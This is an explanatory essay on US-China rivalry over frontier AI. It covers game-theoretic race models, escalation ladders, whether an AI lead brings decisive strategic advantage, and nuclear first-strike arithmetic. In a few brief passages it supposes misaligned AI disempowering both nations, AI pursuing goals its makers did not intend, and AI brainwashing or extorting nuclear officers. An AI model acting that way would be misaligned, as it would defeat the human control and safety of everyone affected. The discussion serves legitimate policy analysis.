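# Military and political conflict over frontier AI, and whether institutions would have time to respond

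## Who is competing over frontier AI, and why neither side slows down

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, along with the computing power, people and trained models behind them. In late 2026, a few American companies build the strongest systems, Chinese developers are some months behind, and both governments treat the technology as a source of national power. The rivalry began as a commercial one but now includes restrictions on trade in advanced chips, and some analysts in Washington discuss military strikes on data centers as an option.

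Much of the argument concerns AI systems more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the US research organization RAND, defines it as a technology that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military relevance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as AI that performs at the level of the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks, and notes that a few people think AGI is already here. Superintelligence is a higher threshold, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Neither threshold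 has an agreed test, so a government that fears a rival's AGI must first decide what would count as evidence of it.

### Who controls the technology

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Meta is also spending heavily. Their Chinese counterparts include DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. The U.S. government influences the contest mainly by controlling what companies can sell and to whom. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended going further with a government program, modeled on the Manhattan Project, to acquire AGI.

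China's main shortage is compute, the chips and data centers that train and run AI. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, finds that few of the strengths Americans often credit to China make up for this shortage. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry consumes almost two thirds of it, and extra power cannot replace missing chips and memory. Talent mostly flows toward America. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. Chinese developers have responded to the compute shortage by getting more out of each chip. The China scholar Kyle Chan described some of their methods in testimony to Congress, which Brookings published as *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026). Several models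 activate only some of their parameters for each piece of text, and DeepSeek has redesigned the step in which a model relates one part of a text to another so that it needs less memory and computation.

Estimates of the resulting gap depend on what people measure. Qian writes that China is "always months behind" on benchmarks of general capability. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, a spring 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, puts the gap at only two to three months, down from an assumed year or more. That is a low estimate from a critic of the chip controls, whose case is stronger if the controls have failed. Still, nobody in this debate claims that China equals the United States in general model capability on the published benchmarks. People in Washington worry about what the benchmarks miss and how fast a lead of months could disappear.

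### Conflict over AI, and the forms it takes

Rendall and colleagues observe that most scholarship on AI and war concerns narrow systems, which are software for a restricted purpose, such as picking out targets or guiding drones. These systems change how armies fight wars that have other causes. In a conflict over AI, someone acts to gain the most capable systems, deny them to a rival or seize them. Similar attacks can occur in both kinds of conflict. Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 as part of a wider conflict with the United States. A strike on a similar building to stop a training run would be a conflict over AI.

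The contest between the United States and China has the highest stakes because both have nuclear weapons. Inside a country, a government may clash with a company over who decides what a model may do, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Political factions may also compete for control of AI, and one of them could use it to take or keep power. Some Americans defend racing as a way to keep superintelligence from authoritarians. Rendall and colleagues reply that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home as well. These struggles are linked because the fear of losing to China gives any government or company a reason to ask for fewer restraints at home.

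States have many ways to act on that fear short of war. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He also wants it to prepare to steal the technology if China gets there first. His last resort is an attack with missiles and bombs, which he calls the most dangerous option, according to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe the steps between theft and bombing, along with the nuclear danger beyond them. Put in order of severity, these acts form an escalation ladder:

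| Step | What a state might do |
|---|---|
| Trade restrictions | Refuse to sell advanced chips or the machines that make them |
| Espionage | Steal research, or the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly damage equipment or spoil a training run |
| Open cyberattack | Disable a data center's systems and accept that the victim will know |
| Physical strike | Destroy a data center with missiles or bombs |
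| Nuclear use | Escalate from a conventional exchange, or strike first in fear of one |

A state can take the steps out of order. It may also misjudge which step its rival thinks an act belongs to. For example, it may consider an intrusion espionage when the rival sees it as the start of sabotage.

### Racing as a game

People usually cite China to explain why the United States does not slow down. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears, that America must slow AI development before it builds something that escapes human control, but can't unless China slows too, and China won't. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts a softer version. In an essay that Qian quotes, he argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, and should therefore keep that lead as large as possible. Qian asked people in Washington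 how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and a country that never considers its lead large enough will never give up any of it to be more cautious.

Abraham and colleagues put the problem in mathematical form. Two countries each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one of them develops AGI first. Four quantities decide what each can expect:

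- A is the value of getting AGI first.
- B is the value of coming second, since the loser can still adopt the technology.
- x is the chance that a cautious country comes first anyway when its rival accelerates. It is less than one half. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance.
- c is the harm that both suffer if either of them accelerates, whether from misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers.

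The RAND study gives these only as symbols, so the numbers here are illustrative. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is one quarter, two cautious countries expect 60 each, the midpoint of 100 and 20. A country that accelerates alone expects 80 (three quarters of 100 plus one quarter of 20) minus the shared harm. Its cautious rival expects 40 minus the same harm, and two accelerating countries expect 60 each minus the harm. The table gives Country 1's results for a small harm and a larger one.

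| Country 1 | Country 2 | Payoff to Country 1 if c = 10 | Payoff to Country 1 if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Cautious | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerates | Cautious | 70 | 50 |
| Cautious | Accelerates | 30 | 10 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 50 | 30 |

With the harm at 10, Country 1 does better by accelerating whatever Country 2 does: 70 beats 60, and 50 beats 30. Country 2 faces the same figures. Both accelerate and end up with 50, although both could have had 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and in general it arises when

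(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is the extra value a country expects from accelerating while its rival holds back. Here it is 0.25 × 80, or 20.

Mutual restraint becomes stable once both governments believe the harm exceeds 20. If the harm is 30, a country that breaks a mutual slowdown gets 50 instead of 60, so neither gains by breaking it alone. But mutual racing is stable too, because a country whose rival has already accelerated gets 30 by racing and only 10 by holding back. Economists call this a coordination game. A forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, makes a similar distinction for nuclear weapons. Building them may resemble a prisoner's dilemma, but deciding whether to use them, given mutual deterrence, is closer to a stag hunt, a game in which cooperation can hold once both sides expect it.

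In the model, greater fear of catastrophe does not remove the bad outcome, because both countries suffer the full harm as soon as one of them accelerates. A country that expects its rival to race therefore sees no safety in holding back, only a loss of 20 points of expected advantage. Fear restrains a government only to the extent that it trusts the other to hold back. For restraint to make sense, each must put the chance that the other will hold back above two in three if the harm is set at 30, or above one in five if it is set at 100. This is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification, meaning ways for each country to check what the other is doing.

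They also concede that a second racer might make catastrophe more likely, which their basic model leaves out. In the example, if the second racer added more than 20 points of harm, holding back would be the better choice even against a rival that races.

Beliefs about the prize matter as much as beliefs about the danger. Suppose the two sides think latecomers can easily copy or adopt AGI, so that coming second is worth 70 instead of 20. The gain from accelerating then falls to 7.5, and restraint is stable even with the harm at 10. If they instead think the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to prevail over all rivals and keep that position), second place seems nearly worthless and restraint becomes much harder.

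### Repeated choices

Real programs run for years, and governments can change course. Abraham and colleagues therefore let the two countries choose again in every round whether to race, until AGI arrives. Each can promise restraint and threaten to race permanently if the other breaks the deal. A country that cheats then gets a one-round head start, after which both race for the rest of the game.

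If the harm is again the smaller value of 10, and ordinary AI progress earns the same in the meantime whatever pace either country picks, the threat of punishment deters cheating as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below one half. Above that, a country that cheats is too likely to win before the punishment begins. Higher earnings from a cautious path would make the deal easier to sustain. A round is the time a country needs to notice that its rival has sped up and to react. If detection is slow or progress is fast, AGI is more likely to arrive within that time, so a deal that held when AGI was far off can fail as it gets closer.

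A second RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), models the United States and China as players who can sabotage each other. Mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but when each side follows its own best policy, the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root also adds "wonder weapons" that come from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and the option of a preemptive strike, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. Repetition can support restraint in the first paper's model but weakens it in Root's, which is a good reason not to rely on either alone. The two papers reach similar conclusions about danger. In Root's model, cooperation becomes possible once the model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of the technology or AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

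Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the payoffs. They start with the values that supporters of racing assume: 4 for racing alone, 3 if nobody races, 2 if both race and 0 for being left behind. Only the order of the numbers matters. They then lower the value of racing alone to 3, because a rival could steal or sabotage the leader's systems before the lead became decisive, and the value of a mutual race to 1, because of its dangers. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but in their revised table racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Their case therefore depends on their further claim that a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

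### Whether there is one race

All these models have two players who want the same prize and see it the same way. Many in Washington share that picture, including President Trump, who has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The technology executive Graylin, who disputes the Washington view, summarizes it in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* as the belief that the two countries are in a decisive race for AGI, that the winner gains a permanent advantage, and that the only rational course is to accelerate while denying chips to Beijing.

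Specialists on China tend to describe its aims differently. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI and want to use AI as a general-purpose technology. The Wire China also reports that China does not appear to be racing toward AGI and that its policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent. Some Chinese thinkers compare AI to electricity, but American Affairs reports that others see robots and other machines that act in the physical world as the path to AGI. The United States leads in large models and software and China leads in physical AI, according to Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*.

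In a CNAS publication, Stokes considers four interpretations of China's conduct and concludes that the answer is a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is not the "North Star" for Chinese developers that it is for Silicon Valley, and it may never be.

It is hard to tell how much of China's focus on cheap models and wide adoption is preference. A country short of advanced chips would focus on them whether or not it wanted AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* cites both industry constraints and Beijing's policy as causes. If the chip shortage eased, China's aims might look different.

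Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, looked at public statements by Chinese officials and companies, at investment and at how far China has concentrated its resources. He found no support for the claim that China is pursuing an AGI race. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that the story of such a race "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". One of his co-authors tells the history in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. American AI companies have found the story useful. The Wire China notes that they have cited competition with China when asking for new energy infrastructure, an end to state regulation and access to copyrighted data.

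Ó hÉigeartaigh's criticism is a strong argument against treating a Chinese race to AGI as established fact. It gives weaker grounds for concluding that China isn't racing, because an interested party can still be right and public evidence might not reveal a secret Chinese program. American policy has been inconsistent. Washington has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the United States has not fully committed to racing.

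But a mistaken belief on just one side could start the race. In the example with the harm at 10, suppose that only Washington thinks second place is nearly worthless, at 20, while Beijing values it at 70. Washington accelerates whatever Beijing does. Beijing would prefer mutual restraint, but once Washington accelerates, Beijing gains 7.5 points by doing the same. Both end up racing, although only Washington thought winning was worth the harm. Rendall and colleagues fear roughly this outcome if the American story takes hold in China.

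CNAS reports that Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Whether talks, laws or courts could still stop one side from taking a decisive lead depends equally on warning time and response time. Warning time is the time between the first sign that others recognize and the point after which they can no longer undo that lead. Response time is how long an institution takes to notice a danger, decide, act and check that the action worked.

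## Whether an AI lead would let one state dominate the others

Governments that worry about losing an AI race often fear that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a worse outcome for them than a weaker economy or an inferior army. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, under which the holder's advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a more exact version, under which a state has this advantage if it can secure the outcomes it prefers across all levers of power and sustain that position indefinitely.

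Both parts of that definition are hard to meet. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, yet it could not get its way everywhere or keep its monopoly.

### Degrees of advantage

A lead in AI is much less than dominance over other states, and people who warn about such a lead often don't say what it would be in. Dario Amodei has written that Chinese projects with a lead could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) replies that drones also require minerals, components, energy, factories and trained military units. One country could have the best model while another has AI working in more factories and vehicles. China accounts for 54 percent of the world's industrial robot installations, according to The Cipher Brief. Bauschard wants anyone who claims a dangerous lead to name the capability, show that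 it works outside a benchmark, and explain why the other side could not counter it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) separates two levels of military superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could project power widely and subdue its adversaries, but they could still respond with nuclear weapons. A "strategic monopoly" would remove even that last defense.

Even a state that is certain to win a conflict might suffer heavy losses. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, says that a state with a decisive advantage has a negligible chance of failing to achieve its objectives against any adversary. He calls it an overwhelming strategic advantage if the state could also achieve them with negligible losses. Suppose the United States could defeat China but would have to divert resources from its own booming economy, lose the gains from trade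 and run some risk of losing cities. Its advantage would be decisive but not overwhelming, and it might well decide to leave China alone.

| Position | What the holder can do | What a rival can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Technical lead | Build better AI than anyone else | Copy it, steal it or counter it |
| Economic primacy | Outproduce and outspend everyone | Defend itself and refuse demands |
| Subnuclear dominance | Defeat conventional forces or wreck infrastructure | Retaliate with nuclear weapons |
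| Decisive strategic advantage | Prevail over all rivals and stay ahead | Make the victory expensive |
| Overwhelming strategic advantage | Prevail at negligible cost | Nothing that would change the result |

The boundary between the last two rows of the table isn't fixed, because it depends on how much harm a government would accept. Patell and Guest write that a state has a decisive advantage only if it can reduce the expected harm from retaliation below an unacceptably disastrous level. A state whose leader would risk losing a city therefore has a decisive advantage sooner than one whose leader wouldn't.

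### The argument as four premises

The case for expecting a decisive advantage from AI depends on a chain of claims:

1. AI that can do AI research makes further progress much faster.
2. Faster progress turns a small lead into a large one before rivals can close it.
3. The leader converts its better AI into weapons or wealth.
4. Rivals cannot retaliate in a way that stops the leader from using them.

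Someone who thought each premise 70 percent likely, given the earlier ones, would put the chance that all of them are true at only 24 percent, which is still high for an outcome this serious.

Support for the first premise comes mainly from the idea of "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research and development fully autonomously instead of assisting people, as it does today. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* calls this the most plausible path to AI dominance. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study (Sytsma, 2026), uses estimates by the researchers Eth and Davidson of how much it would speed up progress. Recent improvements in AI software have had about the same effect as doubling the available compute every six months. Eth and Davidson think automating the research could make software progress three to six times faster, which would cut the doubling time to one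 or two months.

These are projections about a kind of research nobody has yet observed. If progress depends mostly on chips for running experiments, replacing the researchers would remove only part of the delay.

### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose two countries follow the same path, one of them L months behind the other, and capability doubles every D months. The leader's capability is then 2^(L/D) times the follower's. The table shows this ratio for different leads.

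| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 | 8 | 64 |
| 12 months | 2 | 4 | 64 | 4,096 |

A six-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. The best reply to the observation that the United States and China are only months apart is therefore that a few months can be a large gap if capability grows fast enough. Delaney similarly argues that the United States would not automatically prevail by reaching superintelligence a week before China, because what matters is the gap in capability at the time.

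The calculation doesn't show how much of an advantage a factor of 64 would give the leader. In Eth and Davidson's units, the follower would need 64 times as much compute to match the leader's results using its own software. The leader's AI might be far better at designing weapons than the follower's, or only slightly better. A follower with much weaker AI might also be able to defend its networks, if defense turns out to be easier than attack.

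The gap may not last, either. If capability doubles every month for six months and then stops because researchers have used up the easy improvements, the leader reaches 64 times its starting level just as a follower six months behind begins to make the same gains. Six months later the two are equal. The leader has half a year to make its advantage permanent, unless the follower has fallen more than six months behind, perhaps because it lacks the chips to keep pace. Patell and Guest note that rivals might expect an American advantage to be temporary for this reason, or because they hope to gain another advantage outside AI.

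### What theft and imitation do to the gap

Stealing the leader's model reduces a follower's lag to the age of the stolen copy. If the follower starts six months behind and capability doubles every month, a one-month-old copy reduces the leader's advantage from 64-fold to twofold, and a three-month-old copy reduces it to eightfold. If capability doubles only once a year, a one-month-old copy reduces the advantage from 1.4-fold to 1.06-fold, so the theft hardly matters. Theft therefore helps a follower most when progress is fastest, but the copy then goes out of date within weeks and the follower must keep stealing.

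Delaney thinks a large lead may never appear if the country behind can keep stealing poorly secured weights well into a period of recursive improvement. He adds that China might fail to keep up even with the same models, because it has less compute. A country with a quarter of the leader's chips could run roughly a quarter as many copies of a stolen system, so it would have fewer automated researchers and engineers.

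Rivals can imitate a model without breaking into its developer's systems. Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought essay, gives the example of OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI's announcement included a graph showing how performance rose with the computation spent on each answer, and he thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. Customers who buy access to a model can also distill it, which means training their own model on its outputs.

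A reader commenting on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* predicts that leaks will stop once AIs replace the human researchers, because no person will hold the important secrets and no human spy can join the team. A developer could also keep its best model for internal use, which would deny rivals the outputs they need for distillation. But the developer would lose sales, and rivals could still learn something from physical products. Davidson doubts that any country could stop a rival from getting a few chips or robots to take apart.

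The second premise therefore requires both very fast progress and unusually good secrecy.

### From better AI to power

Stokes, in the CNAS study, names five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- consolidated influence over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
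- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which AI systems act against their makers' intentions
- downstream political effects

He stresses that none of these turns AGI into dominance automatically. The AI must be able to do specific valuable tasks, and do them more cheaply than the alternatives. In some cases, turning capability into power could prove unworkable.

The fourth mechanism could take away the leader's power, and Delaney points out that a misaligned superintelligence might disempower both the United States and China. AGI's political effects could also weaken the country that has it. Stokes recommends programs to cushion AGI's effects on society so that social cohesion does not deteriorate at home or abroad.

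One state may find it hard to consolidate influence over information. In "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon expects AGI to help individuals and small groups run more effective influence campaigns, which would spread distrust and make it harder for governments to act. A state that leads in AI could still suffer these effects.

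Growth and military capability are the more direct ways for a leader to gain power over rivals. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) described two versions of the danger to a US Senate subcommittee, drawing on a paper he wrote with his RAND colleague Joel Predd. One is the sudden appearance of a decisive "wonder weapon", which would give an advantage to whoever had it first. The other is a systemic shift in the foundations of national power and military competition, caused by AGI. This shift might, for example, favor forces that hide over forces that search, or large numbers of cheap weapons over a few precise ones.

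A wonder weapon favors its inventor, while a systemic shift favors whoever adopts the technology best. Mitre says the history of military innovation suggests that adoption matters more than making the breakthrough. If he is right, the United States could lead in building models while China leads in using them. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) also look beyond individual weapons in *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with senior national security leaders. They associate the most significant changes with AI's effects on the main functions of statecraft, including the resources that support national power.

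### New weapons

Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is an AI so good at finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's cyberdefenses that its first attack leaves the enemy unable to retaliate with a cyberattack. He asked the senators to imagine a company announcing that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans. According to NSI's 2025 summary of a talk he gave under the same title, another example would be tools that accurately predict the outcomes of complex scenarios, but no such wonder weapons exist yet.

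Hendrycks and colleagues offer a longer list. Below the nuclear level they include a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure, unfamiliar kinds of electromagnetic pulse device, and next-generation drones. Other possibilities would threaten nuclear deterrence itself:

- sensors that make the ocean "transparent" and reveal submarines
- systems that locate every mobile missile launcher
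- a missile defense that stops any retaliation
- a "fog of war machine" that generates elaborate deceptions about what its owner is doing

The argument that an AI lead would bring dominance is strongest for cyberweapons because they are software. A developer could copy one in minutes, while a new drone or interceptor needs a factory. Fearon argues that even if an AGI had brilliant ideas for a drone swarm, people would have to build production lines and settle many small policy questions. The armed forces would then have to learn to use the swarm, which would take thousands more decisions by people with conflicting preferences. He suspects that the largest military gains will go to whichever country uses AGI to make its defense industry radically more efficient, and that doing so depends more on a country's government and society than on its AI.

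*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that the smarter and faster decisions AGI could bring to command would change war less than people expect, given existing political and military realities. For example, a ship could still take days to arrive, however quickly a commander decided to send it.

Early weapons can still affect the course of a war. Fearon cites Azerbaijan, whose early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and Ukraine, which used them to slow Russian advances. AGI could help China find and hit American ships and bases in the first stage of an attack on Taiwan. But he expects better targeting to generally favor defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground. Cyberattacks could also make both sides more cautious, since a general who suspects an enemy has penetrated his systems will trust a complicated plan less.

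That last effect depends on rough equality. Fearon concedes that one state might find every intrusion in its own systems while disabling its enemy's command and surveillance networks. Such a state could gain much in a conventional war, at least in the short run. He doesn't know whether this is realistic, or whether the state could do it without the enemy noticing beforehand. This capability is the most plausible of the wonder weapons, but the victim would still have nuclear missiles.

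### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also come to dominate without attacking anyone. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made part of this case in 2024 in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He thought that automated labor might raise growth to tens of percent a year, and that within a decade the leaders' economies would "trounce" those behind. Robot factories could then supply millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. An economy growing at 30 percent a year would expand almost fourteenfold in ten years. A rival that started at the same size but grew at 3 percent would expand by about a third and end up about a tenth the size of the leader.

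Aschenbrenner assumes that the leader grows faster. Davidson's essay explains how a lead could widen even if every country had the same technology. Today, if two countries both grow at 3 percent, the larger stays the same multiple of the smaller. After AGI, a country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which are themselves labor. More output would buy more labor, which would produce more output, and the growth rate itself would rise. In his simplest model a country's growth rate is proportional to the size of its economy:

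Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is initial output, t is time and k sets the strength of the feedback. Take two economies, one twice the size of the other, and choose k so that the larger starts at 4 percent growth and the smaller at 2. After 20 years the larger is six times the size of the smaller. After 24 years it is 26 times the size. The formula gives infinite output in year 25, so it can only describe the period before some physical limit takes over. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

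The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all other countries traded freely among themselves, they would form a larger economy and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world alone. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a comparable rise would give the United States about 70 percent. (A share of one quarter cannot rise eightfold, but if American output rose from one third of everyone else's to eight thirds, its share would be 73 percent.) The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

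No country can make everything it needs, and the chip industry is an example. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would still be on course to outgrow the others after such a shock. It could use that prospect to demand favorable terms, or it could withdraw from trade gradually.

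Davidson is least sure about the spread of technology. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American companies would earn the most by selling their AI's services abroad. A German manufacturer could use American AI to design robots, and Germany would then have the robots. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales its own companies want to make, including sales to other democracies. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks an American-led bloc that excluded authoritarian states, or a small group that had seized power in a coup, might make that effort.

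Sytsma's study gives this disagreement a mathematical form. He models two blocs, a leader and a follower, with one gap in the quality of their AI and another in how widely they use it. Left alone, both gaps shrink as the follower copies the leader and the leader's market fills up. But wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and better AI encourages wider use. If hardware is plentiful, the gaps widen when

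βρ > λₓλ_z.

Here β is the rate at which a lead in use adds to the lead in quality, and ρ is the rate at which a lead in quality adds to the lead in use. The λ terms are the rates at which the quality gap and the use gap would close on their own. Suppose those rates are 15 and 20 percent a year, so their product is 0.03. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is smaller, and the follower catches up. If both are 0.2, their product is 0.04, which is larger, and the leader pulls away. Modest feedback can therefore produce lasting dominance without recursive self-improvement. A shortage of chips or data centers would not necessarily let the follower catch up, because the leader can spend its extra income on more of them.

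Sytsma ran thousands of simulations, some of which led to convergence and others to extreme dominance. They are better evidence that both outcomes are possible than of how likely each is, because nobody has measured β and ρ for AGI and he let both range from zero to one. He also assumed that AGI can replace human labor completely and that it reliably does what its owners intend. In his model, the follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small than by trying to stop the leader later.

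How fast factories can make more factories also matters. Davidson imagines a company trying to outgrow the rest of the world, starting with $1 trillion of robots and other physical capital and nine months before competitors match its AI. If the capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. But if it doubled in about a year, as he had estimated for the period soon after AGI, it would reach only $1.7 trillion. He later judged faster doubling more plausible, because AI at the end of a burst of self-improvement would be much more capable than the first AGI.

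Growth on Earth must slow eventually, which would let other countries catch up. But less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so space has far more room for growth, and Davidson suggests that a country could make its lead permanent by claiming the solar system's resources while it was ahead. Its rivals would have strong reasons to object, and he leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take more than 60 percent of the new resources.

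He also deliberately leaves out whether other countries would use force to prevent this, which is a large omission. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, yet Fearon argues that its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Before 1945, a state so much weaker than its enemies would have needed a powerful ally. By the same reasoning, AI-driven growth would not let the United States take much territory from a nuclear-armed China.

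A rival's AI lead might still leave China safe from invasion but with little other influence. Delaney counts China's loss of great-power status as near-total disempowerment, even if the Communist Party survives. Under Patell and Guest's stricter definition, a leading state does not have a decisive strategic advantage if it cannot impose its will on a nuclear rival's vital interests, however rich it becomes.

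### Disarming nuclear rivals

To remove that obstacle, a state would need either to destroy its rival's nuclear forces before they could retaliate or to block the retaliation. Strategists call an attack that destroys all of those forces a "splendid" first strike. States guard against one by spreading warheads among submarines, aircraft and mobile or buried launchers, so that they can still retaliate after a first attack, an ability called a secure second strike.

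An attacker would struggle to destroy every warhead in a large arsenal. Suppose a country has 300 warheads and the attacker destroys each one with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others. On average, three survive. The chance that none survives is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | Practically zero |
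| 0.99 | 3 | 5% |
| 0.999 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 0.9999 | 0.03 | 97% |

To be 95 percent sure of destroying them all, the attacker could miss no more than about one warhead in 5,800. Its planners would also need to know that their weapons were that reliable. Fearon doubts that even an AGI could estimate the odds, because the attack would consist of thousands of uncertain steps and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions.

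Edward Geist of RAND makes a stronger claim in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, which Fearon summarizes. An attacker has to combine signals from many kinds of sensor into one accurate picture of where every weapon is. Geist argues from results in theoretical computer science that this task may be impossible for computers, even quantum ones. The defender can also make the task harder at will with decoys and other deceptions, and a better algorithm cannot supply information that the sensors never collected.

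Missile defense could stop some of the warheads the attacker fails to destroy. If the attacker destroys 99 percent of the warheads and intercepts 90 percent of the rest, each warhead has one chance in a thousand of getting through. The chance of escaping retaliation then rises from 5 percent to 74 percent, which still leaves about one chance in four of losing at least one city.

Fearon replies that a threatened country would find other ways to deliver its weapons. It could use missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities along drug-trafficking routes. Russia's worries about American missile defense appear to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that can travel long distances. If AI made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, countries could move their missile submarines into large lakes such as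 Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

However, these measures take time, and rapid AI progress might not leave enough. They are also dangerous. Lawfare predicts that countries afraid of losing their ability to retaliate will turn to high-risk strategies to preserve it.

A more serious problem for the defender is that the warheads' fates may not be independent. They all depend on a command system that tells crews when to launch and confirms that the order is real. Suppose the attacker has a 50 percent chance of disabling that system. If the attempt fails, the attacker still has the 5 percent chance from before. The chance that no warhead is launched is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 52.5 percent. Exploiting this shared weakness helps the attacker far more than a small improvement in accuracy would. An AI with superhuman hacking skills would presumably look for such a weakness first.

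Fearon considers this kind of attack and thinks a well-prepared state could withstand it. Operators already isolate nuclear systems from outside networks to a significant degree, and could do so much more rigorously. They could protect the parts that must communicate by radio with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. Disabled command systems would recover unless the attacker also quickly destroyed the weapons or overthrew the government. Delaney also thinks early superintelligence might fail to disable a nuclear arsenal. He expects that attempts to block missile launchers with small explosions from tiny drones would leave potentially dozens of warheads that could still be launched.

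A single error that affects many targets can also ruin an attack. If the attacker's analysts misunderstand how one type of submarine hides, every submarine of that type may survive.

Fearon says he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort the officers who run the nuclear forces, or the country's leaders. He thinks it pointless to plan for an AI that can do anything physics allows, so he looks for tasks that would defeat any intelligence. For example, if a general chooses his route of attack by tossing a coin in private, no AI can predict the route before he gives the order. This method works well against claims of perfect prediction, but it is less useful for judging the risk of persuasion and blackmail, because ordinary spies already persuade and blackmail some people.

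The case against a reliable first strike is strong when the target has many hidden weapons and an isolated command system, but weaker when it has a small arsenal or careless security. Patell and Guest report that a forthcoming study by Coates also finds a decisive advantage unlikely, because many technical conditions would have to be met at the same time.

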